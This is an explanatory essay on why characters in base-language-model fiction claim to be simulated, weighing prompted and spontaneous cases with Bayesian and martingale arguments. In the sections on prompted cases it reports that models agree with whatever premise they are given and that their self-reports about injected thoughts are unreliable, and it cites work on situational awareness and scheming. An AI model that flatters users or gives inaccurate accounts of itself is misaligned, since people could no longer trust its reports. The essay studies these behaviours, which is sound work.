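# Spontaneous and prompted simulation awareness in the characters of base language models

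## Base models, their characters and the two kinds of case

Simulation awareness occurs when a character in machine-written fiction says that it is simulated, fictional or generated by a machine. The term describes the text and does not imply that anyone is conscious. The puzzling cases come from base models, which are language models trained only to predict text, without the further training that would turn them into chatbots. A chatbot that calls itself an AI is unremarkable because its developers trained it to answer that way. Nobody trained a base model to describe itself, so when a lighthouse keeper in its story remarks that a language model is writing her, a reader may reasonably wonder where the remark came from.

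Often, a character in a base model's story says she is simulated because somebody told her so. In other cases nobody told her, at least not explicitly, and people disagree about what those cases show. Understanding the disagreement requires some idea of how a base model writes a story.

### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) defines the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁…wₙ), where w₁…wₙ is the text so far, called the context, and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. Training adjusts a neural network to reduce its prediction error on a vast body of human writing. Given a context, the trained network returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The keeper climbed the", it might give "stairs" 0.5, "ladder" 0.2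 and "hill" 0.05, and spread the remainder over thousands of less likely tokens (the numbers are invented).

To generate a story, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the context, and feeds the longer context back into the model, which returns a new list of probabilities. Repeating this a few thousand times produces a chapter. This procedure is usually called autoregressive sampling.

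A base model's earlier output comes back as input in the same form as text a person typed. The formula for predicting the next token takes in the context but no separate record of who supplied each token. The model can therefore treat its own sentences differently from a human's only on the basis of their wording.

The story also depends on chance, so sampling again from the same point may take it somewhere else. Shanahan and colleagues therefore picture the possible continuations as a branching tree, which a person with a suitable interface can explore. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object has not chosen one. When the player gives up, it names an object that fits its earlier answers, and if the player regenerates that reply, it will sometimes name a different one that fits equally well. The same applies to the lighthouse keeper. In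 one run she declares herself machine-generated, and in the next, from the same sentence, she complains about the price of oil. Her declaration was one possible continuation, not something she had known and hidden since the start of the story.

### The predictor and the character

When the keeper says "I", the word refers to the keeper, who is a character, or a "simulacrum", as some writers call it. The base model that supplies the probabilities is separate, and we can call it the "predictor".

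The pseudonymous researcher janus set out this distinction in 2022 as part of what became known as the simulator account. As the blog Astral Codex Ten explains it, earlier theorists had expected AI systems to be agents that pursue a goal, genies that carry out orders or oracles that answer questions. Janus argued that GPT, OpenAI's family of language models, fits none of these and is closer to physics. Physical laws govern how events unfold but have no goals, and GPT similarly governs how a text unfolds, given the rules and genres of language. The characters in the text can have goals of many kinds. The blog retells a story from janus about a user who asked GPT a question and got a stupid answer, then asked how a super-smart AI would answer it and got a good one. The same network produced both answers, but the second prompt changed the kind of text it was completing, and with it the kind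 of speaker.

Shanahan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through the idea of role-play. In their simpler version, a dialogue system built on a base model plays a single character. In their fuller version, which borrows from janus, the system maintains a distribution of characters compatible with the text so far, and this distribution narrows as the text grows. They compare the system to a performer in improvised theatre, but insist that it has no private opinions apart from the parts it plays: there is "no such thing as the true authentic voice of the base LLM". If they are right, the keeper is speaking as a character when she announces that she is generated, just as she is when she remarks on the weather.

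Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, restate these ideas for present-day AI assistants and claim no originality for them. A model learns during its first, predictive training to simulate many personas, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Only the first stage applies to a base model, which they liken to an author. In their example, a short passage completed by the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he has been pursuing it himself for months, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this well, the model has to keep track of something that David knows and Linda does not, so a character's ignorance is poor evidence about what information the model has.

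The inference also fails in the other direction. Astral Codex Ten observes that if developers reward ChatGPT for saying that it is Darth Vader, it will say so, and that if they reward it for saying that it is a machine learning model, it will say that by the same process. The second statement is true, which tempts people to take it for knowledge. This explanation does not apply to a base model, because nobody rewarded it for either statement. But a base model's character can also say something true of the predictor without knowing that it is true, simply because it is a plausible thing for that character to say next.

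Marks and colleagues note that a predictor continuing the Linda story must also model the story's implicit author, the person the text suggests is writing it. Human novelists sometimes write metafiction, in which characters discover that they are in a book. A predictor that continues such a novel competently will produce characters who say that someone is writing them, and the implicit author can still be human throughout.

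Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator underlying a model's characters has no beliefs or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". Marks and colleagues are more guarded. They report that people typically view pre-trained models as having no agency of their own, and they set aside, without refuting it, the extreme view that even a base model is an agent using prediction for its own ends. *The Persona Selection Model* also disclaims the idea that a model always stays in character or simulates its character perfectly. These accounts are ways of describing output, with some evidence behind them in the case of assistants, but none of them measures what a base model has inferred about itself. Shanahan and colleagues warn that the line between simulator and character may start to break down once developers fine-tune a model, which is one reason to look at base models first.

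### Prompted, hinted and spontaneous cases

A character could get the idea that it is generated from the prompt, the conversation so far or technical literature in the training data. Shanahan and colleagues list these sources when discussing how a dialogue system might portray its own identity, and add that the material may or may not match reality. One can inspect the prompt and the conversation, and so sort cases by what people had put into them. The invented openings below all concern the same lighthouse keeper.

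- In a prompted case, somebody has told the character that it is simulated or generated, or has asked about its nature. *"Mara," said the inspector, "a computer is making you up as we speak. How does that feel?"*
- In a hinted case, the prompt mentions AI, simulation or a closely related idea but does not apply it to the character. *Mara's brother had left a paperback about artificial intelligence in the lamp room, and she used it to prop the window open.*
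- In a spontaneous case, nothing that a person wrote, at the start or later, mentions AI, simulation or being written. *Mara had kept the light for eleven winters, and the supply boat had never once come late.*

Mara might say that a machine is generating her after any of these openings. If she says it after the first, she is agreeing with the inspector, but if she says it after the last, she has had no help from anyone outside the story.

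The middle class, hinted cases, is useful because a hint can strongly affect whether characters realise they are simulated. Chakrabarti (2023), *Situational awareness example*, is a set of rough notes on sessions with the OpenAI base model code-davinci-002. It describes mentioning simulation, or a film like *The Matrix*, in the prompt as a "trivial way" of getting such realisations. One prompt in the notes has a character tell another that they are simulated, which makes it a prompted case. Another is about a lawsuit against the designers of an AI that destroyed all life on Earth, which makes it a hinted case. Chakrabarti also writes that characters sometimes arrive at the idea without being steered towards it, but claims little rigour for the notes and declines to call the sessions experiments.

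Some characters make the two kinds of case hard to tell apart. Chakrabarti found it relatively easy to get simulation awareness with characters from niche genres, such as the inventors Trurl and Klapaucius from Stanislaw Lem's science fiction. If an opening shows these two discussing lunch and mentions neither AI nor simulation, whatever follows is spontaneous by the letter of the definition. But Lem's stories are full of artificial minds, and a model trained on them can draw on that association as soon as the first name appears. It seems safer to count such an opening as hinted.

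Classifying a case as spontaneous or prompted requires the whole context, because a base model conditions on every token it receives, not just the opening. Suppose Mara's story opens with the supply boat and no hint of simulation, runs for three pages, and then a person adds the line *She wondered what kind of engine had dreamed her.* If Mara says on page four that she is machine-generated, the case is prompted. A reader shown only the opening and her speech would mistake it for a spontaneous one.

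A case is still spontaneous if the model introduces the word "simulation" itself, with no human push toward it. All later text is generated with that word in context, however, so a fifth mention adds much less evidence than the first. A person can also steer the text without writing anything, by choosing which of several continuations to keep. This doesn't change how the case is classified, because the person added no words, but it does affect how strong the case is as evidence.

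The text that determines whether a case is spontaneous or prompted is sometimes hidden. Shanahan and colleagues describe how a dialogue system places a preamble before the conversation that sets the scene and describes the part the system is to play. The user never sees this preamble. A transcript from such a system can look spontaneous even if the preamble described the character as an AI, so classifying a case requires the full context.

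### What the character claims

The other thing to ask of a case is what exactly the character says. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes GPT-3 stories whose characters discuss whether their world is a dream or a simulation, and others whose characters come to suspect that some sort of fiction engine is writing them. Some make fairly good guesses about GPT-3 itself. These are claims of very different strength, and they fall into a rough order:

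1. The character's world is a dream or a simulation.
2. The character is in a story.
3. A language model is generating the character.
4. A particular model or interface is doing so, which the character names or recognisably describes.

Only the third and fourth describe the real situation. The first can sound as if it does because janus and others call the predictor a "simulator", but the shared word is mostly a coincidence. A character who says "we are in a simulation" usually means a computer that runs a whole world with people in it, as in the films. No such world is running behind Mara's lighthouse, where there is only text and a rule for extending it.

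"I am in a story" comes closer and is correct in a limited sense, but it would be equally correct if a character in a printed novel said it. The statement does not address the distinction at issue, which is whether a machine or a human author is writing the story.

The fourth claim is more specific than the third and easier to get wrong. A model's training text is older than the model, so it tends to contain more about earlier models, and a character who names a model may well name a predecessor. Metaphorical claims are also hard to classify. In one of the stories that Astral Codex Ten quotes, a wizard describes an enchanted book that holds many possible narratives at once. A generous reader could take this as a description of a language model, but it could also just describe an enchanted book. A claim that reaches the third level only through interpretation belongs at a lower level until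 someone gives a reason to move it up.

### From the character to the predictor

Simulation awareness belongs to a character and is distinct from situational awareness, which belongs to the model. *Me, Myself, and AI*, a paper that introduces a set of tests for situational awareness, defines it as "a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances". When a character makes one of these claims, it is a separate question whether the predictor has worked out anything about its own situation. The terms are not used consistently, and Chakrabarti uses "situational awareness" for the moment when a character realises that it is simulated.

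The question also doesn't require crediting the predictor with beliefs, which Shanahan and colleagues would refuse to do. Estimating who or what wrote a passage, which we can call source inference, is of some use to any good predictor of text, because a physicist, a child and a spambot continue their sentences differently. If the text so far contains signs of machine authorship, and those signs shift the probabilities for the next token, then the predictor has in a modest sense picked up something about where the text came from. Inferring that it is itself the model generating the text would be a further step. Mara's speech might follow from an inference that a machine wrote the text. It might equally follow from the predictor treating her story as the sort of human-written tale in which lonely people on islands start to doubt their world. Either process can produce the same sentence, so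 the sentence alone cannot show which one did.

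## What each kind of case can show about the predictor

An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. A ratio of 1 means the observation gives us no reason to change our minds, and the further the ratio is above 1, the more strongly the observation supports the hypothesis. To judge Mara's remark, we therefore need to estimate roughly how often she would make it if the predictor had inferred that a machine is writing the text, and how often she would make it if it had not.

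Characters in machine-written text go along with almost anything, which seems like a good reason to throw out every prompted case. In the comic transcripts of AI Weirdness' *interview with a squirrel*, a human wrote the introductions and a reporter's questions, and GPT-3 wrote the replies. Introduced as an AI who is secretly a squirrel, the character said it enjoyed running and jumping all day. Other introductions produced a contented tyrannosaurus and a Chicago River that quite liked the green dye on St Patrick's Day. When the reporter asked how it could be both an AI and a river, the character explained that it lived in a virtual world that faithfully simulated the real one. That answer resolved a contradiction the interviewer had created, though out of context it could pass for simulation awareness.

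*Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (Chalmers, 2023) describes a smaller manipulation by Reed Berkowitz. The engineer Blake Lemoine had asked Google's LaMDA whether it would like more people to know that it was sentient, and its answer was an enthusiastic yes. Berkowitz asked GPT-3 the same question with "not" added before "sentient". The answers from different runs included "Yes, I'm not sentient" and "Well, I am sentient". GPT-3 came in versions with and without further training, so these examples illustrate the problem but don't measure it in base models.

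In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) sampled continuations from a small base model, OLMo 2 1B, at 32 points in its training, using five framings of the same questions in equal numbers. The continuations contained 765 first-person claims to be an AI, and 74% of these came from the framing that asked for a story about a chatbot. If the framing made no difference, that share would be about 20%. Larger models may behave differently, but in this one the prompt largely determined whether the first-person speaker claimed to be an AI.

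A true and detailed prompt does no better. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) writes a sentence telling whatever model is predicting it that the model is being trained at OpenAI, on a particular server. He notes that it is unclear what any given model should conclude from this, since he made up the details and the model processing the sentence might be Google's. A base model processes many sentences addressed to "you", and nearly all of them are meant for someone else.

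### The argument in numbers

Suppose that before reading a story we think there is a 10% chance that the predictor has inferred its situation, meaning only that it treats the text so far as machine-written. The figures in this example are invented. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9, and by Bayes' theorem we multiply those odds by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after reading the story.

| What happens in the story | Chance if the predictor has inferred its situation | Chance if it has not | Likelihood ratio | The 10% becomes |
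|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tells the character that she is generated, and she agrees | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | about 10.5% |
| The character raises it spontaneously | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | about 53% |
| The character raises it spontaneously, but ordinary fiction often has such characters | 5% | 4% | 1.25 | about 12% |

If the predictor has made the inference, agreement after a prompt is nineteen times as common as spontaneous talk. Agreement is still almost no evidence of the inference, because it is nearly as common without it. Evidence does accumulate over independent runs, and 43 agreements in a row would have a combined likelihood ratio of about 10. But that calculation requires knowing both rates of agreement to within a few percentage points. If the true rate is 95% both with and without the inference, the 43 agreements provide no evidence.

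The last row describes the problem with spontaneous cases. A predictor that has learned from human metafiction may produce it without being prompted. An ordinary mistake in the story may also lead to it. Astral Codex Ten repeats janus's example of a Victorian story in which GPT-3 has a character take out a mobile phone. The predictor then has to continue a text in which a human apparently put a phone in the nineteenth century, and a dream or a simulation could plausibly explain the phone. The characters start discussing whether their world is real, but this explanation doesn't require the predictor to treat the text as possibly machine-written.

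It may be unfair to raise the other figure and leave the 5% unchanged, since a predictor that has made the inference will also write ordinary metafiction. If the inference adds 4.5 percentage points to the rate from fiction alone, as in the second row, the comparison becomes 8.5% against 4% and the result is about 19%, which is higher than 12% but far below 53%.

The starting probability also matters. *Situational awareness in Large Language Models*, a forum post, calls situational awareness in the predictor itself rather unlikely, because it would have to help predict the next token during training. Carlsmith is also unsure whether that task would lead a model to develop much of a self-concept. Someone who starts at 1% and accepts the most favourable row of the table ends at about 9%.

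*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives both rates for one kind of self-report by a base model. The researchers altered the model's internal activity by adding a pattern that represents a concept such as "bread". They explained the procedure in the prompt and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. At every injection strength except the highest tested, the base version of Gemma3-27B, replying as "Assistant", claimed to detect one in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with an injection. It did the same in 42.3% of trials without one. The likelihood ratio is slightly below 1, so its "yes" was useless as evidence, which the trials with injections could not have shown on their own.

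### Prompted cases with a control

The same experiments undermine the word "only". When the researchers asked the further-trained version of Gemma3-27B, it reported an injected thought in 10.8% of trials at one of the lower strengths and in none of the trials without an injection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for Claude Opus 4.1, an assistant model, which detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best settings and raised no false alarms in 100 control trials. The base models in that study did no better than chance. All these answers were prompted, since the researchers had described injected thoughts and asked about them. The assistants' answers were still informative, because the prompt alone did not produce them.

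Simulation awareness is harder to control for, because an experimenter can leave out the injection but cannot stop a base model's character from being generated. The experimenter can instead vary what the character is told. At the same point in matched copies of one story, the inspector could tell Mara that a machine is generating her, that a sleeping child is dreaming her, that she is a figure in an oil painting, or that a human novelist is writing her. If she accepts all four statements equally readily, her acceptance of the true one is just agreeableness. If she resists the false ones more, agreeableness alone does not explain the predictor's output.

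The result might still reflect a habit of fiction. Stories contain many dreamers and few language models, so a predictor may predict which of the inspector's statements a keeper would believe without using any information about who wrote this story. Running all four versions twice, once after a passage the model generated and once after a human passage in a similar style, would help test this. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that Mara accepts the machine statement 60% of the time after the human passage and 80% after the generated one, while her acceptance of the other three stays the same. A habit of fiction does not explain that difference well. Neither does general oddness in the generated passage, which should have made the dream statement more believable too.

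The copies also have to match in incidental features such as length. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) gives an example. The researchers had found that a model reported injected thoughts more often when the prompt was about the model itself than when a longer prompt was about another AI, and had taken the gap as evidence that the model had direct access to its own state. When they wrote longer prompts about the model itself, the rates fell to about the level for the other AI, so prompt length seemed to have caused the gap.

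Counting Mara's replies is also inefficient, because the model has to generate each one. One can instead compare the probabilities it gives to "I believe you" and "Don't be absurd" after each statement. Šekrst uses this method to compare matched sentences such as "I feel anxious today" and "You feel anxious today", and notes that it works for base models, which cannot really be asked anything.

Her study also includes a test similar to the false-statement control, in which a preface tells the model that it is a system with no inner life before asking about its inner life. At the end of its basic training, the OLMo model denied having an inner life in 53.6% of continuations with this preface and 41.2% without it. After all its further training, it did so in 92.0% with the preface and 58.8% without it. Šekrst compares this to experiments in which human subjects work out what answer the experimenter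 wants and give it. She argues that a speaker with access to the facts would reject a false premise, and she makes this part of her standard for accepting a machine's report about itself.

If that standard were a test of inference, I would weaken it for a base model so that resistance to the false statements would support an inference, but compliance would not refute one. A predictor can have good information about where a text came from and still write a lighthouse keeper who believes the false statements.

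Another control is to ask the same question about someone or something else. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares what assistant models report about their own behaviour with what they do. Direct self-reports had almost no predictive value (+0.04), and a question about AI assistants in general did better (+0.16), which suggests that the models were drawing on general knowledge. One could ask Mara about the heroine of the paperback in her lamp room. If she thinks a language model is writing that heroine too, her belief that one is writing her is much less interesting.

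Neutral questions avoid much of this problem. "What are you, Mara?" is a question about her nature, so her answer counts as prompted, but the obvious answer is that she is the keeper. If she replies that she is the output of a language model, the question did not give her the idea. The rest of the context has to be neutral too. In the AI Weirdness interview with a Magic 8 Ball, the reporter asks what it is and it replies that it is an AI, but this is less remarkable because the introduction had already called it one.

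In the injection experiments, questions that revealed less about the expected answer also drew less informative answers. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Claude Opus 4.1 answered yes in 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. The rate was 2.1 times as high with an injection, but only two of the 50 injection trials contained anything that suggested awareness of the injected concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that a similar question produced more false alarms and fewer correct detections than the full explanation did in both models tested. When a question doesn't supply an answer, the model also has to guess what kind of answer would be relevant.

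Several consistent prompted answers can provide evidence that a single "yes, I suppose I am generated" from Mara does not. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, Perez and Long (2023) regard the self-reports of current language models as spurious, since they may just reflect what humans would say. They propose making such reports more useful by, among other things, checking that the answers stay consistent across contexts and survive contrary evidence, and looking for internal states that help cause them. Carlsmith says "I am GPT-4" may be a memorised reply, but he thinks that if a model uses the fact coherently across many interactions, we should assume by default that it understands something like it.

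### Hinted cases

When her brother's paperback is in the lamp room, the predictor still has to make it likely that Mara connects the book's subject to herself. The hint makes simulation talk more likely whether or not the predictor has inferred anything, so the ratio will usually lie between those for the prompted and spontaneous cases. If she makes the connection 20% of the time when the predictor has made the inference and 10% of the time when it hasn't (these figures are also invented), our 10% rises to 18%.

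Where a case falls depends on how much the character adds to the hint. If Mara reads the paperback and wonders whether she is a robot, she is following a common plot in fiction. If she remarks that each of her words seems to come from a list of likely ones, she goes well beyond the hint, because the story gives only the book's title. In prompted cases, a character who repeats what the inspector told her adds nothing, but she may add something if she supplies correct details that he left out. Those details may come from technical writing in the training data, and characters in science fiction often apply such details to themselves.

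### When no character speaks up

If spontaneous talk is evidence that the predictor has made an inference, its absence must be evidence against it, but on the table's figures one silent story is very weak evidence. Mara stays silent in 95% of stories if the predictor has made the inference and in 99.5% if it has not, so one silent story lowers the probability of the inference from 10% to 9.6%. A hundred independent silent stories would lower it to about 0.1%, but that result depends on the invented 5% rate at which an inference is supposed to make characters talk.

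That rate might be close to zero. A predictor that treats the text as a language model's output may continue it the way such output usually continues, and most machine-written stories do not contain characters who discuss machine-written stories. Genre could also keep the rate low. A keeper in 1890 has never heard of a language model, so a competent predictor will keep her ignorant of them whatever it has inferred about the text, just as it kept Linda ignorant of David's application.

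Assistant models offer some direct evidence that a network can register information without reporting it. With the concept "ocean" injected, one model denied detecting any injected thought but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed", so the concept was plainly affecting its text. When researchers removed the internal direction associated with refusing requests from post-trained Gemma3-27B, reports of injected thoughts rose from 10.8% to 63.8% of injection trials, while false alarms rose only from 0% to 7.3%. Much of the earlier failure to report had come from a tendency to refuse. Text can therefore be a poor guide to what a network has registered, and looking for an unstated inference means examining probabilities or internal activity. Base models lack the circuit behind these detections, so these results do not show that they hold similar unstated knowledge.

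### What spontaneity contributes

In a spontaneous case, no person put the idea of simulation into the text. This can lower the rate of simulation talk that occurs without inference, perhaps from 90% to 0.5%, so an uncontrolled spontaneous case is usually better evidence of inference than an uncontrolled prompted one. But the idea can still come from the training data.

*Artificial Consciousness as Interface Representation* (2025) describes a test for machine consciousness, proposed by Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner, that would "box in" an AI during development by denying it access to large parts of the internet, then check whether it still began to talk about its own experience. Chalmers agrees that such talk is much weaker evidence if the system has trained on material about consciousness. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) points out that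 a language model that has never met the relevant language will presumably not understand the test, while one that has may be repeating what it read.

Simulation awareness is similarly hard to test by removing text from the training data. A base model that had never read about language models would have trouble producing a character who says that one is writing her. It might produce a character who says "something is choosing my words", but characters written by humans have long suspected that. Removing the fiction about such characters while keeping the technical writing would make a borrowed plot less likely and still leave the predictor the vocabulary it needs. The fact that a case is spontaneous doesn't by itself make a borrowed plot less likely.

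We also can't tell from a published story how many others someone discarded. Suppose a person generates 200 stories and publishes one in which a character speaks up about being simulated. At the 0.5% rate expected without any inference, the chance of finding at least one such story is 63%. At the 5% rate, finding one is almost certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore only about 1.6, which raises the 10% prior to 15% instead of 53%.

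## How a predictor could come to treat its own output as machine-written

Astral Codex Ten reports that, according to janus, characters most often start to suspect that they are written after the model makes a mistake, such as the mobile phone in the Victorian story. Mara's lighthouse story can be another example if we set it in 1890 and have her find a phone in her oilskin. A story can move from such a mistake to talk of a simulation in a few ordinary steps, without the predictor giving much weight to the possibility that a machine wrote the text.

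### From a phone to a simulation

The first step is source inference, which a base model can rarely complete. *Preface to Simulacra and Simulation* explains that the model usually has too little information to identify a single process behind the text. After Mara's opening, its probabilities are therefore roughly a blend of what historical novelists, ghost-story writers and parodists would write next, weighted mostly towards the novelists. Source inference need not involve anything beyond this weighting, such as a separate judgment about the source stored in the network.

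The predictor can then make a mistake by chance. If serious blunders have a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token, about 26% of 3,000-token chapters will contain at least one. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, study a likely reason large models keep making such mistakes. Human language has a long tail of rare words and ideas, so a model must give a little probability to each of a great many of them. When it generates one, the token becomes part of its input and can derail what follows. In their simplified theory, more training data makes these accidents rarer only very slowly, because a larger corpus also contains more things that occur just once.

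A novelist would delete the phone. The sampling program keeps it, and Bayes' theorem shows which explanations gain from this. The figures are invented.

| Kind of document | Probability before the phone | Chance of a phone at this point | Probability after the phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary historical story by a human | 98.99% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.0% |
| Human story involving a dream, time travel or a simulation | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 90.9% |
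| Machine-written story | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% |

The phone makes machine authorship nine times as probable, but the probability is still below 1 in 1,000. The predictor now assigns nearly all the probability to human writers who put phones in 1890 on purpose. If Mara now asks whether she is dreaming, she is doing what characters in such stories do. As *Situational awareness example* points out, the training data contains plenty of material about simulations for the predictor to draw on, from *The Matrix* to Fassbinder's *World on a Wire* and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's simulation argument.

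Some mistakes are harder to explain as part of a dream. The captain of the supply boat might change his name in the middle of a sentence, or a paragraph might recur word for word. Suppose each such mistake is 100 times as likely in machine-written text as in either kind of human story. One of them after the phone raises the probability of machine authorship from 0.09% to about 8%, and a second raises it to about 90%. However, the table leaves out other human sources of such mistakes, such as unedited drafts, bad scans and stories by young children. Including them would shift much of that 90% to human authorship.

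In the last step, a character says that the text is machine-written. The previous step works against this, because a predictor that treats the text as machine-written should tend to continue it as machines usually write. Mara's speech may therefore result more from the probability the predictor assigns to a human being strange on purpose than from the probability it assigns to machine authorship, even when both have risen.

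### Small signs over many tokens

The predictor could also come to treat its output as machine-written without an error as obvious as the phone. Machine text may differ from human text in many small ways, such as using certain words slightly more often, and these differences add up quickly.

Suppose a text has only two possible sources, human and machine. Each token's evidence for machine authorship, in nats, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the machine source to its probability under the human source. Adding the evidence from every token to the logarithm of the prior odds of machine authorship gives the logarithm of the new odds.

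Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 10,000 and each token supplies 0.02 nats on average, which makes a typical token about 2% more likely from the machine than from the human. After 500 tokens:

log odds = ln(1/10,000) + 500 × 0.02 = −9.21 + 10 = 0.79

Since e^0.79 is about 2.2, the odds are now about 2.2 to 1 in favour of a machine.

| Tokens read | Odds, machine to human | Probability of machine authorship |
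|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1 to 1,353 | 0.07% |
| 250 | 1 to 67 | 1.5% |
| 400 | 1 to 3.4 | 23% |
| 500 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 600 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

Five hundred tokens is about a page. For most of that page, the predictor assigns a very low probability to the text being machine-written. That probability then becomes fairly high within a paragraph or two, although the evidence arrives at the same rate throughout.

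The result is very sensitive to the rate. At 0.01 nats per token, the odds after 500 tokens are still 1 to 67, and at 0.03 they are 327 to 1. The rate is also unlikely to stay constant. If the machine source overuses the word "lantern", the first few lanterns are evidence for that source, but by the tenth, another is likely under either source and so adds little evidence.

Applying this to a base model's own story has a more serious problem. The 0.02 is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average over text that the machine source wrote. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) describes this divergence as the expected extra bits needed to encode text from one source with a code designed for the other. But a predictor that starts with 99.99% of its weight on a human author will generate text it predicts a human would write. On that text the average evidence is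 negative, so the odds of machine authorship normally fall.

### Why the estimate should not rise on average

This holds for any coherent Bayesian predictor, meaning one whose next-token probabilities really are a weighted blend of its possible sources and which updates the weights by Bayes' theorem. Let m be its current probability that the text is machine-written. Let M(x) and H(x) be the probabilities that the machine and human sources give to the next token x. Then:

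- The predictor's own probability for x is P(x) = m·M(x) + (1 − m)·H(x).
- After seeing x, its new probability of machine authorship is m′(x) = m·M(x) / P(x).
- If x is drawn from P, the average of m′ is Σ P(x)·m·M(x)/P(x) = m·Σ M(x) = m.

P(x) cancels, and the probabilities M(x) sum to 1 because some token must come next. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is called a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's winnings in a fair game.

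Suppose the human source continues with "the" 55% of the time and the machine source 66% of the time. Drawing "the" multiplies the odds of machine authorship by 1.2, and drawing anything else multiplies them by about 0.76. A predictor that is nearly sure of a human author draws "the" about 55% of the time, so on average the odds stay about the same.

So if the predictor starts at 1 in 10,001, its average estimate over many stories will still be 1 in 10,001 after 500 tokens or 50,000. The estimate can move far from that average in individual stories, but because it is a martingale, the chance that it ever reaches a given level is at most the starting value divided by that level. It therefore reaches the 69% in the table in at most about 1 in 7,000 stories.

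So a perfectly coherent predictor can produce an occasional spontaneous case, but not a high rate of them, if they come from source inference starting at these odds. Its estimate is also badly wrong, because every one of those stories is machine-written and the average probability it assigns to that stays at 0.01%. Its prior came from training data written almost entirely by humans, and conditioning on its own output does not, on average, move its estimate away from that prior.

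For the same reason, a small chance on every page that Mara will announce that she is generated does not make the announcement inevitable in a long enough story, even if she can hardly take it back afterwards. Suppose that in 1% of stories a character has a 10% chance of speaking up on each page, and in the rest nobody ever does. The chance on page one is 0.1%. If it stayed there, a thousand-page story would contain an announcement about 63% of the time. But each page without an announcement makes it less likely that the story is one of the 1%, so the total chance can never exceed 1%.

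### Taking one's own words as evidence

A coherent predictor can still draw bad conclusions from its own output. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. The model must then choose a box without being told where the prize is. It picks one at random, treats the choice as though the expert had made it, and becomes certain that the prize is inside, although it is right only half the time.

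The probabilities still form a martingale. Half the runs become certain of box 1 and half of box 2, so the average probability for each box remains 50%, but no evidence supports the certainty in any run.

In a longer example, the model imitates an expert at a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out far more often than the others. Ortega and colleagues show three runs in which the model treats its past choices as evidence about which machine is best. In two of them, it mostly keeps returning to a bad machine. In three other runs, the model learns only from the payouts, and it ends up on the best machine each time.

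They apply the same analysis to language models, where the hidden fact might be the writer's intention. Mara's phone fits this analysis well. A human who put a phone in a story set in 1890 would have had a reason. The predictor drew the phone from the tail of a distribution, for no reason, then continued as though there had been one and later supplied the dream or the simulation as that reason.

The proposed remedy is to treat the model's own tokens as interventions, written do(x), instead of observations. The phone would stay in the story, and later sentences would have to be consistent with it, but it would no longer count as evidence of what the author intended. In the two-source calculation, the probability of machine authorship would then stay at the value set by the human-written prompt, however long the story runs. The remedy would therefore remove the delusion, but it would also prevent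 the model from using its own output to infer whether a human or a machine wrote the text.

It also requires the predictor to identify which tokens it generated, but a base model's context does not record this. With such a record, the predictor would not need to infer from the style of the last page that it had generated that page.

Ortega and colleagues expect the difference between the two treatments to be small when the outside text is very informative about the hidden fact. If they are right, a stray phone should be less likely to change the kind of story Mara is in after a long, detailed human opening than after a short, ambiguous one.

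### What could make the estimate rise

The cancellation in the proof depends on drawing tokens from P, the predictor's own distribution. If they come from another distribution Q, the average new estimate is m·Σ Q(x)·M(x)/P(x), which exceeds m when Q sufficiently favours tokens that are more likely under the machine source than under P.

Sampling settings are one way to get such a Q. Temperature sharpens the model's probabilities when it is below 1 and flattens them when it is above 1. Truncation discards the least likely tokens. If a program always picks the likelier option in the example with "the", the odds of machine authorship grow by a factor of 1.2 at each such point. Fifty such points multiply the odds by about 9,100, which raises odds of 1 to 10,000 to nearly even. This assumes that the machine text in the training data favored obvious words, which is plausible if people had generated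 it with similar settings.

A temperature above 1 makes unlikely words such as "phone" more frequent. Low temperature and truncation exclude most of these words but make the prose suspiciously predictable. Cao and colleagues say that truncation methods have become standard practice, so anyone applying the martingale argument to a published story should first check the settings used to generate it.

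A person choosing between branches also changes the distribution, and can do so much faster. Picking from ten continuations can make a favoured kind of passage up to ten times as likely at that point. Doing this at four successive points can make a favoured path up to 10,000 times as likely after reading only 40 continuations, which is enough to find the 1 in 7,000 story. Astral Codex Ten calls its passage about the wizard and his enchanted book the product of a "rigged demo", because janus chose among branches for a long time and the blog then quoted the best parts.

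Finally, the predictor may not be coherent. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related martingale property in models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using simple synthetic data in which the order of the observations carried no information. A Bayesian predictor that generates extra observations for itself should not, on average, change its predictions, because it has learned nothing new. In some settings the models' predictions did drift, particularly over longer runs. A real model may therefore not obey the martingale in a story, but the tests did not involve authorship and give no reason to expect a drift towards "machine-written" in particular.

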